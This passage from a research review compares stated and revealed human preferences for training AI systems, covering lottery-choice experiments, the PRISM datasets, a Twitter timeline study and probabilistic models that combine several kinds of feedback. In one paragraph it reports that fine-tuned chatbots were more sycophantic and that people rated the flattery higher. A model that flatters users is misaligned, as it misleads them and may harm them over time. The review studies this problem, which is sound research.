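Most researchers respond to such mismatches by changing the model of how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead influence people to answer as the model assumes. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

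Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. Someone who compares the points in each clip (partial return) prefers A, but someone who judges the decisions (regret) prefers B, because the vehicle can still finish with 40 points, compared with 35 after clip A. Most RLHF algorithms assume partial return, although earlier work found that regret describes people's answers better. If someone prefers B because of regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return may learn that coins are bad.

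Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people follow a chosen rule:

1. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This brought answers close to either rule, but it requires knowing the reward function already, so it serves only as a demonstration.
2. They taught people the rule beforehand, which also worked well. In a follow-up with a new task, however, training failed for one of the rules, possibly because it tired people out.
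3. They changed only the wording of the question. This helped significantly for some rules in some settings.

The researchers say that these methods don't change a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to answer. This is plausible in the grid game because the researchers set the points. Training someone to count the points in a particular way doesn't change how many points each outcome is worth, and researchers can check the learned reward function against the real one.

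The claim is harder to defend for questions such as whether an answer about politics is fair. If people form their preference while answering, there may be no earlier reward function that the training could leave unchanged, and a rule for answering becomes part of the preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgment because they believed their answers would train a system.

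Researchers could follow people after the training to test whether it changed their preferences or only made their answers easier to interpret. In the latter case, a reward function learned from those answers should better predict what people choose later, in other settings and without instructions. If those later choices also shift towards the rule, the training has changed the preferences it was supposed to measure.

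## Actions, statements and ratings compared in the same people

When a person's choices, instructions and ratings disagree, a developer has to decide which to follow. One way is to collect two kinds of data from the same people and see which better predicts what they later do or say. The result depends partly on which later behaviour the researchers treat as correct.

### Predicting paid choices

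In the experiment by Ellis and Huang, participants had money at stake in both their choices and their instructions. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 also chose from the new pairs on each person's behalf, once after seeing only their earlier choices and once after seeing only their prompt. The experimenters drew one decision at random from the person's own choices and the agents', and paid out the chosen lottery.

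Ellis and Huang kept 267 of the 296 people who finished. They excluded six whose prompts contained nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted text into their prompts.

| What Claude received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

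The gap between choices and prompts is statistically reliable but small, less than half a question out of 13. Claude got 65% right without knowing anything about the person. The prompt added 6 points to that, and the choices added 9. Claude seems to have used the choices well, because a standard economic model of risk-taking with logit errors, fitted to the same choices, predicted only 75% of the answers correctly.

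Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistencies. Two choices from easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because most people make the same choices on easy pairs.

People's prompts averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from their choices averaged 1,546. People more often used words like "highest" and "chance", and Claude more often used "expected" and "value". Since Claude's prompts worked about as well as the choices themselves, a text can convey nearly everything useful in 13 choices. Writing such a text is hard for some models too. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote predicted 71%, no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when given Claude's prompts.

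### Who gains from showing instead of telling

Results varied widely between people. Choices predicted better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better agent, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

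Choices had the largest advantage over prompts among people who departed from expected utility theory. In this theory, developed by von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person maximises the expected value of a reward function, not of the money itself. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The first preference alone fits the theory, since a cautious person may take the certain $30 even though the gamble pays $32 on average. But the second pair only divides each chance of winning by four, which under the theory should not make anyone switch from the $30 option to the $40 one. Ellis and Huang gave each participant four opportunities to make switches of this general kind. Among people who made none, choices and prompts predicted about equally well. Each switch lowered the prompt-based agent's accuracy by 4.1 points and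 the choice-based agent's by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

The experiment treats people's later choices as the truth, so this result can be interpreted another way. Someone who writes "go for the best average payout" and then keeps picking the certain amount may have described their preference badly, or may have described it accurately and then failed to act on it. In the second case, their earlier choices would reflect the same failure. An agent that copied those choices would score well, while an agent that followed the instruction would score worse for doing what the person asked. Choices therefore have their largest advantage over instructions among the people whose choices are the most doubtful measure of what they want.

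Random mistakes also limit how accurate any agent can be, as they did for the InstructGPT reward model. Someone who picks their preferred lottery 85% of the time will repeat their own choice only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The second set of pairs resembled the first but did not repeat it exactly, so the results do not show how often participants would have made the same choice twice. An accuracy of 74% may be close to the best anyone could achieve.

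Predictions based on choices differed from those based on prompts on 25% of questions for Claude and 28% for GPT-5.4. When given both on those questions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang link this difference to Anthropic's use of written principles and OpenAI's use of human feedback in training. That may be the reason, but the two models differ in many other ways.

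Each question had only two options, so when two predictions conflicted, exactly one was right. For Claude, the conflicts made up a quarter of the questions and accounted for the entire three-point difference in accuracy, so the choices were right in about 56% of conflicts and the prompt in about 44%. Claude sided with the prompt in two-thirds of conflicts, which probably made it slightly less accurate by this standard, unless it could tell which prompts to trust.

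### Importance scales and ratings in PRISM

The PRISM dataset allows a similar comparison for chatbot responses, which differ in ways that are hard to list, whereas lotteries differ only in amounts and probabilities. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data were collected. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave and filled in a survey about themselves and their preferences. Then they held conversations in which up to four models answered their first message. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the score from 1 to 100 that it recorded, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

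In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether people give higher ratings to responses with the qualities they say they value. They analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. They call these ratings revealed preferences. The stated preferences are the importance scores people gave on sliders for seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity. People put many of the sliders near the top, with averages of 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, so Chen and colleagues compared each person's score for an attribute with that person's average across all seven.

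They first looked for each attribute in the text itself, counting numbers and capitalised words for factuality and cautious phrases for safety. If stated priorities guide ratings, someone who puts factuality above their other priorities should raise their ratings more for numbers and names than other people do. On average across the seven attributes, a one-standard-deviation increase in priority raised the value of the matching text feature by 0.09 rating points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

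The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured attributes by what people perceived. After each conversation, participants had rated how factual, safe or creative their chosen response was. The researchers averaged these ratings for each of the 21 models, using only other participants' answers. People who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, with an average coefficient of 0.93 points. The average fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

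The result for text features was probably near zero because the text measures were poor. The count of numbers and capitalised words hardly predicted whether a participant perceived a response as factual, and the response's length predicted this better. A person can care about factuality and reward responses that seem factual without favouring those with more numbers and capitalised words. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence that people do not know what they want.

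The result for perceived attributes also needs some caution. An average over many people contains less noise than a count of words in one response, which could explain part of the difference. The models' profiles were also very similar across attributes, with an average correlation of 0.92, because people perceived good models as good at everything. After Chen and colleagues removed this general quality, the coefficient fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. Even a coefficient of 0.93 is small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst response in a conversation.

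### Requests about length

Length, which the importance scales did not cover, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. This may not hold for longer texts, because PRISM's models were instructed to keep their answers under 50 words, and people may value an extra sentence more in a very short answer than in a page of text.

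Chen and colleagues searched the comments people wrote after each conversation for requests such as "shorter" or "more detail". People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less, and people who had asked for longer ones rewarded it more. This was also true when the researchers counted only comments written before the conversation in question. They estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give almost no extra points for length. The search found at least one request for a shorter answer from only 7% of participants, so few people came close to this.

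A comment about length probably works better than a slider about factuality because it is about the feature that varies between responses, and the person writes it just after reading some of them. But the comparison doesn't show that free text is better than a scale, because participants had no scale for length. The comments also depend on what people saw, since a participant who happened to get rambling answers would have had more reason to ask for shorter ones.

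This analysis was exploratory, and its search rules were crude. The rules found only about a fifth of the requests a human coder identified, and roughly a quarter of the conversations they flagged contained no such request. Chen and colleagues recommend testing direct questions about length and other visible features, which would be a fairer comparison.

### Why personal information added so little

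Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A model with no information about the individual's preferences got 65.8% of pairs right. Of the information about the individual that they added, the person's comments from other conversations gave the largest reliable gain, 0.13 percentage points. Neither the importance scales nor personal weights estimated from the person's other ratings brought a detectable gain. Replacing the general model with a more flexible one that also ignored individual differences improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

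Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that people differ in how much weight they give to length, with a mean weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses. Those people are hard to identify because participants had a median of only six conversations. Weights estimated from half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those estimated from the other half. The researchers found nearly the same lack of correlation when they simulated data with stable differences of the size they had estimated. The figure of 0.13 points therefore mainly reflects how few conversations each person had.

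### More choices per person

For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected much more data from each person. Sixty readers answered a survey about how much and why they read, which genres they liked and which qualities they valued, such as a gripping plot or skilful language. Each then picked the better text in 100 pairs of 150-word extracts from novels, poems and stories, some written by AI. These picks, which the researchers call revealed preferences, are ranking data.

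Readers disagreed with each other a great deal, so models had individual tastes to learn. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best model that used survey answers to tell readers apart reached 62.4%, and combining the two kinds of data did not help. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have asked too little, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how survey answers relate to choices, or that readers' survey answers may contradict their choices.

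These figures probably overstate the advantage of choices. The researchers tested each reader's model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best accuracy on the ten test pairs, which inflates the score. If ten models guessed independently at random, each would average 50%, but the best of the ten would average about 74%. Successive versions of one model are much more alike than independent guessers, so the inflation must be smaller here, but it could still be considerable.

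A simpler model trained on the same choices, without picking the best round, scored 62.4%. A language model given only the reader's survey answers and demographic details scored 61.4%. In this comparison, the survey predicted almost as well as 90 choices, though the simpler model may have been too weak to make full use of the choices. Accuracy rose with the number of training choices, so the models were learning something real about each reader.

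The survey was also at a disadvantage because a reader who loves gripping plots has little chance to act on that preference in 150 words taken from the middle of a story. As with the text measures in PRISM, a poor prediction may mean that the question and the test were about different things.

### The same people two years later

In September 2025 Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants. Each person talked with four unlabelled models side by side, in four conversations on different subjects. The first model was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama. The researchers had fine-tuned the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with an added component that learned each individual's taste. The fourth was a Llama model whose prompt described the person, using either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of what the person had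 written and how they had rated responses.

People picked a favourite after the first response. After the full conversation, they ranked and rated all four models and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription, up to $10.

| Model | Favourite after the first response | Rating compared with ordinary Llama | Weekly payment compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
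| Fine-tuned with individual taste | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Llama with a description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

On average, the measures put the models in the same order, and the payments are roughly proportional to the differences in rating. The small gain from individual taste is also consistent with the result of Chen and colleagues.

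The measures agree much less well for individuals. Ratings and payments identified the same best model 72% of the time, and ratings and rankings 69%, although people gave these answers about the same conversations in one sitting. With four models, chance agreement would be 25%. A developer can therefore use any of these measures to find the best model overall, but each may give a different answer about which model suits a particular person.

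Behaviour agreed least with the other measures. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The model that ranked first in these records matched the one people said they preferred only 30% to 39% of the time. But these records are weak data on behaviour, because participants had instructions to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, and someone may write more to a model because it misunderstood them. The low agreement therefore does not show how far paying subscribers' behaviour would differ from their ratings.

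The poor result for descriptions in the prompt is not good evidence against stated preferences either. The models given descriptions wrote shorter first responses, averaging 262 characters compared with 355 for the fine-tuned models, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being someone's favourite. Once the researchers accounted for length, the descriptions no longer significantly lowered the models' chances of coming first. The models were also small, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models.

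A more direct test of descriptions had GPT-4o play each participant. It received the person's demographic details and their own account of their values and wishes, read their four conversations, and ranked the models. Its top choice matched the person's favourite 40% of the time, while the top choice according to the person's own ratings matched it 69% of the time. So the descriptions may have helped somewhat, although GPT-4o also tended to favour whichever conversation appeared first.

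Kirk and colleagues also showed participants the wishes they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected what they wanted. This may overstate how stable their preferences were, since people easily approve of their own words. When allowed to edit the text, nearly half did, and the average edit changed about 120 characters, or roughly 20 words, of a text that was originally two to five sentences long. Having people write their wishes again without seeing the old version would have been a stricter test.

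Participants also found it more acceptable for developers to use explicit judgments or stated wishes than to infer preferences from things such as chat history or psychological traits, with average ratings of 74 and 53 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### A timeline built from what users say they want

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by action data, so they allow a test based on real behaviour. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. At the time, the algorithm chose posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or react in some other way.

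In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. The researchers used these answers to build a third timeline of the ten tweets each person wanted most.

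Overall, users valued the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they valued its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. So the algorithm seems to have held people's attention with political tweets that they said they did not want.

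The timeline built from users' answers was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. It is reasonable for people to want less anger aimed at them, but giving them this may leave them with a more one-sided view of politics. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, that hostility fell sharply without giving users more content from their own side.

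These results depend on a pool of about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the algorithm. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained any. The researchers also did not record what each participant clicked on, so the evidence about behaviour comes from the algorithm's predictions and Twitter's earlier experiments. The third timeline was bound to satisfy stated preferences best, because the researchers used those preferences to build it.

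### Ideal preferences and the standard of truth

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) comes closer to testing what happens when an algorithm follows one kind of preference instead of the other. In a pre-registered experiment with 6,488 people, some received recommendations tailored to their actual preferences and others to what they would ideally want. The second group clicked on somewhat fewer recommendations, but felt better off, considered their time better spent and were willing to pay more for the service.

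The algorithm that followed actual preferences got more clicks, but the other one did better on people's own assessments. This fits the inversion problem, in which a system predicts behaviour well without serving the person. But people may also call an educational article time well spent because they think they should. The higher willingness to pay is some evidence against this explanation, since it is at least a different kind of answer from a report of feeling better off.

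A kind of data tends to have an advantage when the test takes the same form. Earlier lottery choices predict later ones well partly because people face a similar task and repeat the same habits. In PRISM, however, a person's comments slightly improved predictions of which response they would rate higher, while weights estimated from their other ratings brought no detectable gain. Those weights did improve predictions of the scores themselves. When there are only a few noisy ratings per person, a clear sentence from someone may therefore help as much as their ratings do in predicting which response they will prefer.

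Several measures can agree and still mislead if they share a fault. In PRISM-X, the fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the others, and people gave sycophantic conversations higher ratings and rankings. Kirk and colleagues warn that such traits may harm people over time, and judgments made minutes after a conversation cannot detect that harm. They also want future studies to replace hypothetical payments with real stakes. Real payments would discourage exaggeration, but they would not remove the bias toward sycophancy, because people can be willing to pay for flattery.

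Researchers could ask people about the cases where two kinds of data conflict. In the lottery experiment, agents that used choices disagreed with agents that used prompts on about three of 13 questions. Ellis and Huang could have shown participants both predictions on those questions, explained where each came from, and asked which they would want an agent to follow. The answers would help show whether a disagreement came from a badly written prompt or a choice the person regretted. They would still be statements, though, and some people might form the preference only while answering.

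## One probability model for all three kinds of data

A developer who has a click, a sentence and a ranking from the same user can use the rules of probability to combine them, if all three are evidence about the same reward function. But a reward function scores outcomes, such as a short or a long summary, and a sentence is not an outcome. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a general solution, developed with robots in mind. They treat every signal as a choice the person made, often without realizing it.

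### Every signal as a choice

To use a signal, the analyst has to supply three things:

1. A choice set C, which contains what the person did and what they could have done instead.
2. A grounding function ψ, which translates each option in C into the outcome, or mix of outcomes, that it favours.
3. A value of beta for this kind of signal.

If the person's reward function is r, the logit choice rule then gives the probability that they choose option c:

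P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ_k exp(β × E[r(ψ(k))])

where the sum runs over every option k in C. E[r(ψ(c))] is the average reward of the outcomes that ψ assigns to c. The formula needs an average because an instruction such as "keep it brief" fits many different summaries.

| Signal | Choice set | Outcome that the grounding function gives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two options shown | The chosen option itself |
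| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The behaviour itself |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of all behaviour that fits the instruction |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is. Nothing: it carries on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | Reward: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person had expected it to do |

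For comparisons, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, and for demonstrations, the whole-path model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes. The other rows require more interpretation. Someone who presses the off button shows that they would rather the robot stand still than do what it was about to do. The row on punishment reflects studies in which people rewarded and punished a system relative to their expectations. On this reading, a thumbs-down means that an answer was worse than the user expected, not that it was bad. To use a thumbs-down as data, the analyst has to guess what the user expected.

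The choice set also affects what an instruction means. A robot could obey "do not go into the water" by not moving at all, but someone who wanted that would probably have said "stay put". Because "stay put" is also in the choice set, the formula gives a low probability to someone saying "do not go into the water" when they want the robot to stay still. Similarly, a one-word summary satisfies "keep it brief", but a user who wanted one word could have asked for it.

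Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. They ground each function in the behaviour it produces in the situations where the engineer tested it, and treat it as evidence about what the engineer wanted, not a complete statement of it. An analyst could treat importance scales the same way, so that ratings of 80 for accuracy and 40 for brevity would stand for the responses those weights select.

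Ratings of single responses fit this model less well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) describe a rating as a choice among numbers, and map each number to the behaviour being rated. Every number then leads to the same outcome, so the logit rule would make a 2 exactly as likely as a 9, whatever the reward function. When they train reward models, they drop the rule for ratings and fit the reward directly to the number. This is sensible, but it assumes instead that people report their reward with some error added.

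An analyst who is free to pick the choice set, the grounding function and beta can describe almost any act as a roughly sensible choice. So even where the formula fits, the range of behavior it covers is not evidence that people choose this way. The formula is better seen as a way to make those three assumptions explicit.

### A click, a sentence and a ranking

If the signals are independent of each other once we know the reward function, the analyst can multiply their probabilities:

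P(r | all signals) ∝ P(r) × P(c₁ | r, C₁) × P(c₂ | r, C₂) × …

Each signal has its own choice set, grounding function and beta. P(r) is the probability of the reward function r before any signals arrive.

Take the user who opened the long summary, later typed "keep it brief", and then ranked a short summary above a long one. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "prefers short" and "prefers long", and they are equally likely at first. Under each hypothesis, the summary of the preferred length has a reward of 1 and the other has 0.

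| Signal | Assumed alternative | Beta | Effect on the log-odds of "prefers short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the long version | Stops after the short one | 1 | −1 |
| Types "keep it brief" | Asks for more detail | 2 | +2 |
| Ranks the short one first | Ranks the long one first | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | | | +2.5 |

With a beta of 1, a user who prefers long summaries opens the long version 73% of the time, and one who prefers short summaries opens it 27% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so one such choice changes the log-odds by 1, the natural logarithm of e. When two options are one reward unit apart, this change always equals beta. The total of 2.5 means odds of about 12 to 1, or a 92% probability, that the user prefers short summaries.

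If the analyst instead gives the opening a beta of 4, the total becomes −4 + 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the probability falls to 38%. The user did the same things, but the analyst now concludes that the user probably prefers long summaries.

Jeon and colleagues interpret beta in terms of how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. If that average is all we know about the person, the logit rule is the most spread-out distribution that fits it, and a smaller shortfall means a higher beta. In the example, a beta of 1 implies that 27% of decisions to open or skip the long version are mistakes, and a beta of 4 implies that fewer than 2% are. Either figure is defensible, and three signals from one user are too few to show which is right. Tapping a button takes no thought, which suggests a low beta, but the user then has to spend time reading, which suggests a higher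 one.

The other two assumptions matter less in this case. If the user could also have said nothing and still received a short summary, typing "keep it brief" adds 1.48 to the log-odds instead of 2, and the final probability is 88%. If "keep it brief" leads to a short summary only four times in five, because the user sometimes means "brief unless I need detail", it adds 1.6 and the final probability is 89%.

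The list of hypotheses can matter much more. Suppose we add a third, that the user prefers short summaries in general but wanted the long version of that particular report. This hypothesis fits all three signals. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the new one's final probability is 72% when the opening has a beta of 1, and 95% when it has a beta of 4. Raising beta no longer favours "prefers long", because the new hypothesis also explains the click. However, a hypothesis that allows an exception for any occasion will fit any record, so an analyst would normally give it a lower starting probability than the simpler ones.

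### When signals depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities treats each signal as independent evidence. But a user who has just asked for brevity may rank the short summary first only to be consistent. If the ranking adds no information beyond that request, the analyst should leave it out, which lowers the log-odds to 1 and the probability from 92% to 73%.

People also choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have steered it onto a better path shows that they thought stopping was better than any correction they could make. Jeon and colleagues call this "meta-choice" and model it by applying the logit rule twice, once to the kind of feedback and once to the particular signal.

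One test used a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was best. In another, a correction was best. The robot learned more from the same feedback when it also considered the kind of feedback the simulated person could have given but didn't. For example, when the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, the robot could infer that reaching the goal was important.

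The method made results worse when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, because the robot treated that choice as informative. This is a real risk with chatbots, since a user who never writes instructions may be satisfied, or may not know that the assistant would follow them.

### Joint estimation in economics

Economists had worked on a similar problem thirty years earlier. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published a method for estimating one set of tastes from both actual choices and hypothetical choices in surveys. *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, by Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, explains why both are needed. Cost and travel time often rise together on real journeys, so actual choices may not show which of them travellers mind. Survey answers can separate the two, but they may not match what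 people would do.

The method gives each option i a reward V_i, which is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its taste coefficient. The probability of choosing i is proportional to exp(V_i) in the actual choices and to exp(μ × V_i) in the survey. Most of the coefficients are the same in both, so μ is the beta of the survey answers relative to that of the actual choices. Each source can also have its own terms, such as a tendency to favour trains when answering a questionnaire. The analyst then finds the coefficients and μ that maximise the joint probability of both sets of choices.

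Unlike the analyst in the summary example, the economist can learn the relative reliability from the data, because the choices involve more than one attribute. These invented figures show how:

| Source | Effect of one more hour | Effect of 1,000 yen more | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | −0.6 | −0.4 | 1,500 yen |
| Survey A | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1,500 yen |
| Survey B | −0.3 | −0.1 | 3,000 yen |

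Both coefficients in survey A are half those from the actual choices, so its respondents seem to have the same tastes but to answer less reliably (μ = 0.5). No single μ fits survey B, because its respondents give price less weight relative to time than people did in the actual choices. The difference is in tastes, or in how people express them, rather than in noise.

Real estimates are never this exact, so economists use a statistical test. They fit a model to each source separately, then fit one model to both, assuming shared tastes. They double the resulting drop in log-likelihood, and if the result is larger than chance would usually produce, they reject the assumption of shared tastes.

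Morikawa and colleagues applied the joint method to travel between two Japanese districts, a journey of two to three hours by train and four to six by bus or car. They had 255 actual choices from travellers with more than one option, and 434 hypothetical choices from bus and car passengers. Only four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages, and the railway wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by adding more.

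| Data | Value of an hour's travel on a business trip |
|---|---|
| Actual choices | About 1,500 yen |
| Hypothetical choices | About 400 yen |
| Both together | About 560 yen |

The estimate of μ was 1.33, which would make the survey answers slightly more reliable than the actual choices, but it was not significantly different from 1. Morikawa and colleagues don't report a test of whether the survey answers and actual choices reflect the same tastes, but their published likelihoods are enough to calculate one. The test statistic is 14.3. If the tastes were the same, it would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. So the large gap between 1,500 and 400 yen may not be just noise, although both figures are imprecise.

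This result has two possible explanations besides a difference between what people say and do. The hypothetical choices came only from bus and car passengers, while the actual choices included those of train passengers, who may have different tastes. The calculation also treats every answer as independent, although each respondent answered for several scenarios. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007) criticise this assumption in *Combining RP and SP data* because one person's answers are not strictly independent. The assumption exaggerates the amount of evidence.

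The joint model predicted that 13 high-grade trains a day would raise the railway's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%. It also reproduced the current shares exactly, but this does not support the forecast, because the method adjusts the model to match them.

Economists also use ratings to model choices. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, treat ratings as signs of hidden attributes, such as how comfortable a train feels, which then help to explain people's choices. They therefore don't have to treat a rating as a choice between outcomes.

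### Fitting a beta for each kind of feedback

AI researchers have often set beta to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this matters. They gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback that followed it, and found the beta that made the feedback most probable. They could then use that beta to learn an unknown reward function from the same people.

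Most of the tests used simulated people in small grid worlds. Each test used 20 pieces of feedback to estimate beta and five more to learn the unknown reward function. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot. When the simulated people made many errors, the fitted beta led to much better behaviour than a beta of 1 and did about as well as the true beta.

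Setting beta too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a user who prefers short summaries opens a long one by mistake. This lowers the log-odds that the user prefers short summaries by 1 at a beta of 1, and by 4 at a beta of 4. If the user never makes mistakes, a beta that is too low only leaves the analyst less certain than necessary. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who cannot estimate beta well to guess low.

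This advice is good for a single kind of feedback, which is what those tests used, but it is less safe for a mixture, because underestimating one source's beta gives the others too much weight. If the opening in the summary example really has a beta of 4 and the analyst cautiously assumes 1, the probability that the user prefers short summaries rises from 38% to 92%. A cautious analyst would have to lower all the betas in the same proportion, which would bring the probability closer to 50% without changing which preference it favours.

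Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. A fitted beta helped when people were short-sighted or noticed only the most intense moments of an experience, but not when their planning was too optimistic or pessimistic. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a model of the actual bias. A low beta can make the analyst appropriately cautious about biased feedback, but it doesn't correct the direction of the error.

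They then studied seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made demonstrations hard by having the controls slip. They estimated beta from four of the reward functions and used it to learn the fifth. Fitting beta improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting beta helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request.

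The sample was very small, and the participants were following reward functions that the researchers had assigned. Assigning these functions made it possible to measure beta, but it is also the main obstacle to using the method elsewhere. A developer can tell someone to value red squares at 3 points, but cannot assign them a taste for short summaries and then see how reliably they express it.

### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

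A demonstration can rule out many reward functions at once, and a comparison can then show which of two similar ones is right. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues use demonstrations to form a rough estimate of the reward function, then choose comparisons to refine it. Because people find robots hard to control, they set beta for demonstrations by hand at 0.02 in most experiments, while beta for comparisons was 1.

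The robot chooses each comparison by its expected information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. Suppose a car is learning how fast to merge into traffic. If it asks about 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, it cannot predict the answer, but the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart, so the gain is close to zero. If it asks about 20 and 30 and has no idea which the person prefers, a confident answer provides almost a full bit of information. Real participants also found questions chosen this way easier than those from an earlier method that considered only the robot's uncertainty.

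In simulations, one demonstration plus ten comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in moving a robot arm. But in the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one.

Bıyık and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, either with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated person would do about equally well with both. The real participants thought the robot did the task better after the training that included comparisons, and they preferred that system. They did not find it easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. The result shows that real people's demonstrations were worse than the simulation assumed. Nobody trained the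 arm with comparisons alone, so the study did not test whether the single demonstration helped.

Researchers disagree about whether demonstrations should always come first. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, because a demonstration is equally informative at any time but a robot can choose better questions after seeing one. The proof holds for a single question but is not a strict guarantee for a series, because the robot picks the best next question rather than the best sequence. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

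Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request, and it did best by requesting demonstrations early and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on beta. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, but comparisons were more informative when people made many errors, even if both kinds of feedback had the same beta. Someone who chooses almost at random among thousands of possible actions will usually do something uninformative, whereas a comparison can focus on the one difference that matters. The two results are compatible because Jeon and colleagues simulated people who made no errors.

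### Six kinds of feedback at once

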